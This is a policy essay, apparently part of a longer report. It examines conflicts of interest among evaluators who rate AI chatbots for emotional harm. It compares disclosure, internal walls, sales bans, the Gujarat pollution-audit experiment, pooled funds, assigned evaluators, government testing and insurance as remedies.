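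Disclosure may do more to change vendors' behaviour than readers'. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. A therapy company that evaluates AI products could likewise ask someone else to score its own. It could not so easily stop selling therapy, so disclosure would have less effect on its ratings of rivals.

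Expert readers do not reliably adjust correctly for disclosed conflicts either. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial than when the government had, even when the trial was rigorous. In an experiment at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) showed authors' conflicts of interest to some peer reviewers but not others. Across almost 1,500 manuscripts, the information made no significant difference to the reviewers' scores.

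Neither group could have known the right adjustment, because a disclosure reveals that a tie exists but not how much it changed the result. Suppose a therapy company scores its own chatbot 82 and a rival chatbot 74, and discloses that it sells the first. A reader who subtracts 5 points for the conflict would still prefer the company's chatbot, by 77 to 74, but a reader who subtracts 12 would prefer the rival, by 74 to 70.

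Researchers with many disclosures can sometimes work out that figure. Baghai and Becker could do so for Indian credit ratings because agencies had to disclose their other income from each client. A comparable rule for AI ratings would require vendors to name every rated company that pays them and disclose how much each one pays. mpathic's statement that some of the labs it rated may be clients would not satisfy that rule, nor would the Youth AI Safety Institute's list of funders, which omits amounts. With names and amounts, a regulator could check whether developers scored better with the vendors they paid.

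The rule would have to apply to everyone, because voluntary disclosure can hurt the most open vendors. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Under its policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, the test is whether full publication would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". Gyges criticised METR using its own disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges praised METR's candour but argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. The criticism may be fair, but an evaluator that had not disclosed these ties would have avoided it.

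### What an internal wall can do

A company that keeps both its evaluation and product businesses can try to put a wall between them. If the wall is complete, the people who design and score the tests do no selling or product work, their pay does not depend on product sales or on winning clients, and they report to someone responsible for neither, such as a board committee.

Judging by its published work, Spring Health might have to change a lot to wall off its testing team. The researchers who validated VERA-MH held equity in the parent company, some of the test's designers had also helped study a mental wellness chatbot, and the chief product officer announced the score of 82. Under a full wall, the testers would hold no shares, other people would study the company's chatbots, and the testing team would publish the score.

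Separating raters from sales staff can protect them from direct pressure, such as a request for a gentler score before a contract renewal. If the raters also don't know which developers are clients, they cannot favour clients, even unconsciously. The credit rating evidence gives this some support, since Griffin and Tang found that an agency's monitoring staff made stricter assumptions than the staff who issued its new ratings.

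Changing how people are paid is less certain to help, since Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found bias even in advisers on a fixed fee. People who identify with a company may want its product to do well even if their bonus doesn't depend on it.

The best-known trial of internal walls was in investment banking. In 2003, ten large banks settled US regulators' charges that the wish to win business from companies had influenced their analysts' advice on those companies' shares. The settlement made the banks separate research from investment banking, with different reporting lines and no link between analysts' pay and banking revenue. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before and after this and related reforms. Analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares,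 but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations.

Several rules changed at about the same time, so the study cannot show how much the walls contributed. The remaining reluctance is a bad sign for safety ratings, where failing to condemn a dangerous product does more harm than slightly overpraising a good one. The Indian rating agencies are another warning, because they gave their consulting clients higher ratings even though separate subsidiaries did the consulting. That comparison didn't include agencies without such subsidiaries, so the bias might have been larger without the separation.

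### One owner on both sides

An internal wall separates employees, but the profits from both businesses go to the same owner. Suppose a company earns $40 million a year from a therapy chatbot and $1 million from evaluating chatbots. If an honest low score for its own chatbot would cut that chatbot's sales by 5%, it would cost the owner $2 million, twice the evaluation unit's revenue. The evaluators might never hear about the loss, but the owner decides how many people the unit employs, who leads it and whether to keep it open.

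The owner can also influence the ratings without changing any scores. It can ask the unit to start with suicide risk, where its chatbot is strong, and leave dependence for later. It can delay a report until after a product launch, or fund tests of rivals more generously than tests of its own product. Each decision has an ordinary business explanation, and the raters can truthfully say that nobody interfered with their work.

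A stronger wall would also limit these powers. The owner could commit to a budget for several years, let the unit choose its own topics and publish without approval, and allow only outside trustees to dismiss its head. Apollo's and METR's agreements with developers show that companies will sometimes accept limits on what they can hide. An owner has less reason to accept such limits when the evaluators are its own staff, since it would be paying for a unit it could not control and that could damage its main product.

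A company with thousands of employees can keep two teams apart, but a start-up may have one psychologist who writes the scoring guide, advises clients and improves the chatbot. The start-up could hire outside clinicians to do the scoring and publish the results. That would protect the scores from the conflict of interest, but the company would still choose what to test.

Outsiders cannot see whether an internal wall works, because a company can publish an organisation chart that shows separate evaluation and product teams even if their members mix informally. A regulator would need records that a company does not normally publish, including who contacted the raters during a test, which drafts executives saw, how the company set the raters' pay, and which completed tests it decided not to release. Someone without a stake in either business would then have to check those records, and the company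 should not choose that person on its own.

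## Separating evaluation from sales

An internal wall between evaluation and sales leaves both businesses under one owner. Separation goes further by barring the evaluator from selling certain products or services. A client ban covers sales to the companies the evaluator rates, and a market ban covers sales to anyone in the market it rates.

The choice between a client ban and a market ban matters most for vendors that have their own products. Suppose a therapy company rates ChatGPT and sells its own chatbot to employers. It sells nothing to OpenAI, so a client ban would not affect it, even though an employer that loses confidence in ChatGPT may become its customer. Under a market ban, the company would have to choose between rating chatbots and selling one. mpathic advises AI developers whose models it may also rate, and a client ban would be enough to remove that conflict.

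The two bans differ less for rankings than for audits. Under a client ban, an auditor that examines one company can still advise all the others, but a vendor that ranks chatbots from ten developers can't advise any of the ten, which might leave it with few developers to advise.

### Bans on selling to the audited company

The best-known client ban is in Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002), which the US Congress passed after Enron collapsed. The section bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a company it audits "contemporaneously with the audit". These services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and doing management's work. An auditor that also kept a client's books would be checking its own work.

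The firm can still sell its audit client other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee (a group of independent directors) approves them in advance. The client must disclose the approval to investors. The committee may approve small jobs late if nobody realised at the outset that they were non-audit work and they make up no more than 5% of what the client pays the firm that year.

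The ban covers only audit clients. The rule that put it into practice, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, lets firms sell "any nonaudit service to nonaudit clients". According to the rule, each firm could also pick up consulting clients that other auditors were no longer allowed to serve. The large firms' consulting revenue later grew again, mainly from companies they did not audit.

AI evaluators could make a similar swap. One vendor could audit developer X and advise developer Y, while another did the reverse. Neither would check its own advice, but both would still gain if developers in general believed they needed help.

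The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, restricts the auditor's sales for a longer period than the US law does. The auditor must not have sold the company any services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise to sell none for 12 months afterwards. It also cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Because the audits are annual, an auditor that stayed for ten years would have to give up related sales to that company for about twelve years.

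Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), related services include consultancy, training, developing or maintaining systems, and even one-off tests that the company commissions for internal purposes. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a vendor that privately tested a developer's model in the spring could not audit it that autumn. This would stop vendors from using a cheap private test to win the audit, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the model best.

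Neither law mentions competitors of the audited company, but Article 37 requires auditors to have no conflict of interest with that company. A regulator could argue that a direct competitor has one, though the text doesn't settle the question.

### Bans on selling in the same market

The EU's AI Act sets independence rules for notified bodies, the organisations that governments authorise to check high-risk AI systems. Under the rules, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31*, a notified body must be independent of the system's provider, the provider's competitors, and other operators with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid other work that might compromise their independence, especially consultancy.

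A therapy company could not assess a rival's product under this rule, no matter how well it separated its staff. But the act does not automatically classify companion chatbots as high-risk, so the rule does not cover many emotional-harm ratings.

ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products, processes and services, makes a similar distinction. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a new edition came out in March 2026, and accredited inspection bodies have three years to move to it. ISO (2026) describes the main change as a reduction from three categories of independence to two, Type A and Type non-A.

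NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), published by Australia's accreditation body, sets out the requirements for Type A and Type non-A inspection bodies. A Type A body cannot design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects "or similar competitive items", and it cannot be part of a company that does. A body that fails these requirements is Type non-A and must keep responsibility for inspection separate from its other work. The same person normally cannot both make and inspect the same item.

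ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), which covers the previous edition of the standard, describes compliance with the main Type A requirements as "binary". An inspection body in breach had to end the situation that caused the breach and could not compensate with extra controls. A regulator would find this rule easier to enforce than a separation between evaluation and sales within a vendor, because the regulator can look up what the vendor sells.

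The categories could also be used to label results. If VERA-MH's results were labeled "Type non-A", an employer would know that the publisher might sell a similar product, but not how much to discount the score.

The ban on using similar items could rule out many tests if a regulator applied it literally to chatbots. These tests use a language model as the judge, and that model may compete with the one it is judging. The AI Act lets notified bodies use assessed systems that they need for their own operations. A Type A scheme for chatbots would need a similar exception, perhaps on condition that evaluators combine judges from several developers.

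### The Forum's letter and the remaining gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. They want evaluators who work inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, to have no "other significant commercial business" with such companies. Read literally, the condition covers all frontier developers, so an evaluator working inside OpenAI could not have a large advisory contract with Anthropic either. In accounting, Sarbanes-Oxley would allow a firm to audit one company while holding a large advisory contract with that company's competitor.

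The letter does not define "significant". Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Readers can't tell whether Accenture meets the condition without knowing how much other business the two companies do with each other. mpathic would probably fail it, because leading labs pay for its advice.

Spring Health lists Microsoft as a customer, but it might still meet the letter's conditions, none of which addresses evaluators that compete with the companies they assess. The signatories may not have needed such a condition, because few evaluators of catastrophic risk sell a rival model. Its absence is a serious gap for emotional harm, and AEF-1 addresses it only through disclosure. The letter is also a request, with no penalty for a company that ignores it.

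The table shows how far each rule covers the five kinds of conflict.

| Rule | Rating one's own product | Rating a rival's product | Selling the remedy | Money or access from the rated company | Ownership and staff ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In part: no auditing of one's own bookkeeping | No | Yes, during the audit | Some other fees, but not the audit fee | In part: a one-year rule on senior staff |
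| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes | Not expressly | Yes, including a year before and after | Fees for related services and fees that depend on the result | Yes, for ties to the audited company |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consultancy fees | Yes, in general terms |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the remedy counts as design, supply or maintenance | Staff pay that influences results | Yes, including common owners |
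| Forum's letter | Yes, for frontier developers | Only if a frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator | Yes, if the business is significant | Other significant business and pay that depends on findings | Ownership and governance |

None of these rules removes the fee for the evaluation itself or the evaluator's need for the company's cooperation. A vendor that sells only evaluations may depend even more on its next contract, because it has no other income.

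### Whether selling other services harms audits

Separating evaluation from sales is worthwhile only if selling other services makes evaluations worse. Researchers have studied this question for years in accounting, and their results conflict.

*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined financially distressed US companies. An auditor with serious doubts about whether a company will survive the next year should issue a going-concern opinion, a public warning that managers have reason to fear. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, they would give fewer of these warnings to companies that paid them more for other services. The study found no significant link between these fees and going-concern opinions. The researchers suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and damage to their reputation than they could gain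 from being lenient.

These deterrents are weaker for AI vendors, because a bankruptcy exposes a missing warning much more clearly than emotional harm exposes a wrong rating.

Other researchers looked at less visible forms of leniency. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, a sign that managers may have adjusted the accounts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that the evidence of bias depended heavily on how researchers measured such adjustments.

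The amount of other work a vendor does for the companies it rates may also matter. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business describes a study in which audit quality fell once non-audit work made up about a quarter of the fees an office earned from its audit clients. An AI vendor that earned $4 million from the companies it rated would reach that level if $1 million of it came from advice. A regulator could cap such work instead of banning it, but it should not simply copy the figure, because the study looked at accounting offices and the decline could reflect distracted staff as well as bias.

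There is less evidence about market bans. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* notes that most earlier research on consulting and audits concerns services sold to audit clients. In *The Revival of Large Consulting Practices at the Big 4*, Maksymov introduces one exception, a study of the four largest accounting firms, which have bought many consulting firms since the late 2000s. The researchers measured audit quality by how often companies later had to correct their published accounts. Quality at local offices improved after the firm bought a consultancy offering services related to auditing, and declined when the services were unrelated.

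The improvement supports therapy companies' argument that their clinical knowledge makes their tests better. But the study does not show that an evaluator can be fair to a rival, because an accounting firm that buys a software consultancy does not usually start competing with the companies it audits.

The effect of consulting is also hard to isolate in real firms, because clients and auditors choose each other. Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality*, avoided this problem by using experimental markets to compare auditors who sold consulting with auditors who did not. They were particularly interested in consulting for companies the auditor did not audit. They also submitted their design for review in advance. A regulator could test AI evaluators in a similar way by giving some clinicians paid advisory work with one developer, asking them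 to score anonymous transcripts from another, and comparing their scores with those of clinicians who had no such work.

Indian credit ratings are probably a better guide to AI ratings than these audits are. Auditors apply detailed accounting rules and face lawsuits, while a credit rating, like a safety score, is largely an opinion. The Indian agencies' higher ratings for their consulting clients are a good reason for a client ban. The case for a market ban rests more on drug trials, where companies that tested their rivals' drugs usually found that their own worked better.

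### The shortage of qualified evaluators

Few people can judge emotional harm well, and the main objection to separation is that it would exclude many of them. A market ban would have stopped Spring Health from publishing VERA-MH's ratings of other companies' chatbots while it sold its own AI.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. They argue that public bodies and academics are more independent than private auditors but may be less efficient and flexible. In those industries, public bodies did more of the auditing when the potential harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, and companies' claims were costly to check. These conditions arguably all apply to emotional harm. But the comparison doesn't show which division of work between public and private auditors produces the best audits.

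The shortage is also less severe for scoring than for test design. Scoring a conversation takes a trained clinician, and most clinicians do not work for AI companies. SIM-VAIL recruited 27 of them. Far fewer people can turn clinical knowledge into a software test, but universities have done it, as ImpactBench shows. A regulator could therefore require independent scorers immediately and allow more time to find independent test designers.

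### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period lets people who leave a company work for an evaluator after a wait. Suppose 60 people can design a good emotional-harm test, and 40 of them work for companies with products. Barring those 40 from evaluation would leave 20. If five people a year left those companies to become independent evaluators and each waited a year, only five would be waiting at any time, and the group of 20 would grow by five a year after the first wait. The wait would exclude far fewer experts than a permanent ban on anyone who had ever worked for a company with a product.

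Section 206 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers auditors who go to work for companies they audited. An accounting firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on its audit at that firm within the past year. An AI version could bar an evaluation organisation from assessing a developer for a year after one of its evaluators took a senior safety job there. The organisation would then have a reason to ask its staff early about job talks.

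A one-year wait may be too short to change someone's loyalties, and a clinician who still holds shares in a former employer has a financial conflict no matter how long the wait is. The rule would also have to require people to sell their shares. Even then, the rule would not help with someone who planned to return to the company later.

### Clinicians who advise without deciding

Therapy companies' clinicians can contribute to an evaluation without controlling the rating. The heart associations have a similar rule for their guideline panels, where members with ties to competitors can join the discussion but not vote. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the test, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. The companies' clinicians could advise on developing the test and take no part in collecting or judging the evidence.

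Under the EU's audit rules for online platforms, an auditor may hire outside specialists. They can pool their expertise, but each must meet the independence requirements individually. Article 37 also requires the audit report to list any third parties the auditor consulted. A regulator could apply the same distinction between hired specialists and consulted third parties to chatbots. A therapy company's clinician could comment and be named in the report, but could not join the team that scores a rival.

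Companies' advice can still bias a test. If a company's clinician suggests giving more weight to crisis hotlines, the panel that sets the scoring guide needs to know whether that company's chatbot is especially good at mentioning them. The panel could require written suggestions, publish them with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, and seek comments from several competing companies. These steps would work poorly against a bias the companies share. For example, if all their chatbots handled crises well but encouraged dependence, no company would have much reason to suggest harder tests of dependence. The panel would also need advice from people such as hospital clinicians and former users.

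### Spun-off test bodies

A company can keep its test in use by moving it to a separate organisation. ISO/IEC 17020 can be used to check whether the separation is real. As NATA explains, a Type A inspection body can share an owner with a company that makes similar products only if the owner cannot influence inspection outcomes. The same condition applies to shared board appointees and senior managers. A contract that gives the other company authority over the inspection body also disqualifies it from Type A status.

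A subsidiary would not be enough if the parent could still influence its findings. For VERA-MH, a full spin-off would mean transferring the code and scoring guide to an organisation whose board Spring Health did not appoint. The testers would have to give up their shares in Spring Health, which could no longer decide which version of the guide to use or which results to publish. The company's 2025 proposal for independent governance went only part of the way.

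The new organisation would also inherit its former owner's scoring guide, including any gaps, so clinicians from other employers would need to review the guide early on.

Separation can also be temporary. Between 2000 and 2002, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers sold their main consulting businesses or took them public, but they later built new ones. An evaluation body could start selling advice a few years after its spin-off, unless its charter or a regulator prevented it.

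The hardest problem is funding the new organisation. If the former parent provided most of its budget, the parent could still influence it by threatening to cut that budget. The organisation could instead charge the developers it rated, but it would then depend on companies that wanted high scores.

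## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Having someone other than the rated companies pay the evaluator would not be enough to make it independent. A company that can choose its evaluator can still look for a lenient one, even if all evaluators charge the same.

Suppose a law requires every chatbot to score at least 70, and five evaluators each charge $50,000. If they would honestly give one company's chatbot 61, 65, 68, 72 and 75, and the company knows how strict each evaluator is, it will hire one of the last two. The three stricter evaluators lose the work, and in time they have to relax their standards or find other clients. Nothing changes if the government pays the $50,000, as long as the company still chooses. Requiring companies to publish every score would not help, because this company needs to hire only one evaluator to pass.

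Taking away the company's choice of evaluator without fixing the fee lets the evaluator charge a great deal for a good report, because the company can no longer go elsewhere.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that under the leading US proposals for independent AI audits, developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. One of these proposals, a bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors.

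### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing both who chooses and who pays the evaluator can work comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid. The system already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But the regulator barely reviewed the audits because it thought they were inaccurate. Auditors and plants told the researchers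 that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which covered proper measurements and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

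| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | About $480, from the plant | About $900, from a central fund |
| False reports that a reading was within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Reports that put airborne particles just under the limit | 73% | 39% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, while the repeat measurements found only 14% in that range.

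Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Their readings at plants under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because plants expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports. The size of the fall is uncertain, since it shrinks to about 0.11 when the researchers reduce the influence of the most extreme readings. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the pollution limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for the worst offenders. More honest chatbot ratings would likewise improve the products only if a bad rating had consequences.

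Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the effect of each one is unknown. They doubt that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even with a fixed fee. Assigning auditors would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, and higher pay without repeat checks would leave auditors free to take side payments. Checks alone would deter auditors only weakly, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

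The accuracy bonuses probably had an effect of their own. They began only in the second year, and reported pollution under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonuses at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

Bonuses would also be the hardest part to copy for chatbots. A repeat pollution reading comes close to the true level, but a second score for emotional harm is another evaluator's opinion. If evaluators were paid more for matching a second team's scores, one who correctly noticed a new kind of dependence that the second team missed might earn less.

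Random assignment and fixed fees are easier to transfer, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they would work without the other changes. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The researchers knew of no market in which the audited company did not hire its own auditor, so a similar reform for AI would have few precedents.

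### Four proposals for AI

The table compares four proposals for AI and how each would deal with a vendor that sells a rival chatbot.

| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Does it remove a rival vendor's conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Companies, through the fund | Only if the fund bars such vendors |
| Public assignment | A public board, perhaps by lottery | Companies | Only if the board bars such vendors |
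| Government testing | Nobody, since the government does the testing | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Yes, unless the government uses such a vendor's staff or test |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The company, through its premium | No, but the insurer has a reason to look for bias |

Choosing an evaluator fairly does not fix an audit that examines the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Kalkar and colleagues find that US measures on independent verification mostly concern catastrophic risks from the leading developers. If a law required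 testing only for risks from biological weapons, even an evaluator chosen by a fair lottery would learn nothing about dependence.

### A pooled fund

Companies can pay into a pooled fund whose administrator chooses and pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would help with the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. Evaluators would rotate between companies.

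The main objection to a voluntary fund is that companies can leave. A developer that disliked several reports might stop paying, and the administrator would know this when choosing the next assessor. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta funds the Board through a trust that initially received $130 million, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a Board member's contract. This protects individual members, but the Board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

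A fee based on capital spending also works poorly for companion chatbots. A small company that builds a companion on another developer's model may spend almost nothing on data centres, even if many lonely people use its product. A fee based on the number of users would reflect the risk more closely.

Kalkar and colleagues would require companies by law to pay into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a testing plan. A committee would judge the bids on quality and security, then compare prices only among those that met the standard. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. It would also set money aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could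 block.

Compulsory fees have precedents. US drug companies have helped pay for the FDA's reviews since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. But public companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves, so the auditing precedent shows only that compulsory fees can be collected, not that someone else can successfully assign the auditors.

The committee would have a lot of power over a small field, and evaluators might learn to please it as they now please developers. Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms and recusal rules for its members, but acknowledge that many of the organisations their plan needs do not exist yet. All four researchers list the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation as an affiliation, and a compulsory fund might bring work to people in their field.

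### Assignment by a public board

A public board could assign evaluators without running the whole fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign evaluators, run the fund, and accredit the auditors. Companies could choose whether to pay its fees, so one that expected a bad result could stay out unless its customers or regulators insisted on it taking part.

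In May 2010, the US Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a similar system for credit ratings. *Senate moves to curb ratings agency conflicts* (Rooney, 2010) reports that the amendment was meant to stop the securities industry from shopping around for a security's first rating. A board made up mostly of investors would have matched agencies with issuers. According to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*, the board would have had to consider a lottery or rotation, and issuers could not have requested a particular agency. MinnPost (2010) describes another option, a partly random formula that factored in agencies' past performance.

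Standard & Poor's objected that assignment could reduce competition and make ratings more alike. According to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*, it also warned that investors might think the government endorsed the ratings. The agency had an interest in keeping the old system, but its warning about endorsement is fair because parents could easily mistake a score from a government-appointed evaluator for the government's own verdict.

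The objection about competition is weaker, since agencies could still compete on accuracy if the board gave more work to the more accurate ones. But this would be difficult with evaluations of emotional harm, because the board would have no record like loan defaults to check their accuracy against.

Senator Christopher Dodd, who wrote the wider bill, said that Franken's idea had merit but needed more study. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the final law required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless another system would serve the public better.

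In December 2012, the SEC published a report that, according to the law firm Orrick, considered an assignment system, changes to an existing programme, and different ways of paying agencies, then recommended a roundtable. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page shows that panels at the May 2013 roundtable discussed unsolicited ratings and alternatives to letting issuers choose and pay rating agencies. The SEC never set up the assignment system. Legislators who want one for chatbots could set a date for the first assignments, so that a regulator cannot put off the decision indefinitely by studying it.

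They would also need to decide what happens after the first rating. Franken's amendment covered only initial ratings. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a company that received a poor score from its assigned evaluator could hire a more lenient one and advertise the new score instead.

### Testing by a government institute

A government institute could test chatbots itself. It would have no chatbot or advice to sell, so this proposal would remove more of the commercial conflicts than the other three. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that some proposals go further and would have a government body approve AI systems before release, much as the FDA approves drugs.

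The main objection is that governments have their own interests. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country or support its policies may not welcome a harsh report. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of US federal agencies, and therefore prefers private auditors under federal oversight. But political pressure could also affect the clearinghouse the Federation proposes, because the government would oversee that too.

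Government institutes may also lack the expertise or equipment to run their own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines three joint tests by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute with the same role in a test of emotional harm could contribute its clinicians' knowledge but have little say in scoring the results.

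### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's products before covering them and charge more for riskier ones. An insurer whose assessment was too generous would probably pay out more in claims than it expected.

Suppose an insurer covers a single $100 million claim with a true chance of 2% a year. Its average payout would be $2 million a year. If it accepts a flattering assessment that puts the chance at 1%, it might charge only $1 million a year. It would then lose an average of $1 million a year, whereas an evaluation vendor that made the same mistake would lose money only if someone noticed.

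A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear the cost of its leniency. An insurer that was too harsh would lose customers to cheaper competitors. An insurer that hired a therapy company to assess a rival's chatbot would therefore have a financial reason to check whether the assessment was unfairly negative.

Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. They think general-purpose AI would be harder to insure because its risks may be global, and that insuring it would require strong liability laws. An insurer has little reason to assess a risk carefully if courts rarely make developers pay for the harm.

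Emotional harm may be easier to insure than a global catastrophe because it usually affects one person at a time, although a bad update could harm many users at once. The larger problem is that insurers lose money from successful claims, which are a poor measure of harm. A family may sue after a suicide if there are months of recorded conversations, but someone who gradually stops seeing friends probably won't. Insurers would therefore have good reason to measure how a chatbot responds in a crisis, but much less to measure whether users become dependent on it. They might also keep their assessments private, in which case parents and regulators would learn little from them.

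### When the evaluator sells a rival chatbot

Random assignment and pooled pay make it harder for a vendor to profit by pleasing the company it rates. They do not stop a therapy company from profiting when a rival's chatbot does badly, and random assignment could make this conflict more common. A company that chooses its own evaluator is unlikely to pick a competitor, but it could be randomly assigned one. If four of ten qualified vendors sold competing chatbots, a developer would have a 40% chance of being evaluated by a competitor.

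Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge its assigned evaluator if it could document a conflict of interest. A company could use this to remove an obvious rival, but it would have no reason to challenge an evaluator whose conflict works in its favour, such as one that hopes to sell it advice later. The fund or board would have to look for those conflicts itself.

Repeat checks like those in Gujarat could also help, because they can expose scores that are too harsh as well as too generous. The second team would have to come from outside the market too. Otherwise, two therapy companies might agree that a general-purpose chatbot was dangerous, when both would gain from saying so.

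The simplest solution is to bar vendors with competing products from the pool, as the EU's AI Act does for the bodies that check high-risk systems. In the example, this would leave only six vendors, making it easier for developers to guess who might evaluate them next. The remaining evaluators might also think alike. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". They propose grants for training and for new evaluators to gradually enlarge the pool.

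Barring a vendor would achieve less if the remaining evaluators kept using its test. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, evaluators would submit their methods before the committee chose an evaluator, so the committee could first ask who developed each test and what else that developer sells.

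## What the law now asks of those who audit companion chatbots

California lawmakers have not adopted any of these ways of taking the choice of evaluator away from the rated company. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed three laws on AI audits, all of which let a company choose and pay its own auditor. SB 1119 (Adam's Law) requires audits of companion chatbots that children use, AB 1405 sets rules for the auditors, and SB 813 creates a state designation that evaluators can apply for. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), SB 1119 is the only US law that requires independent child safety audits of these products.

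### Who needs an audit, and when

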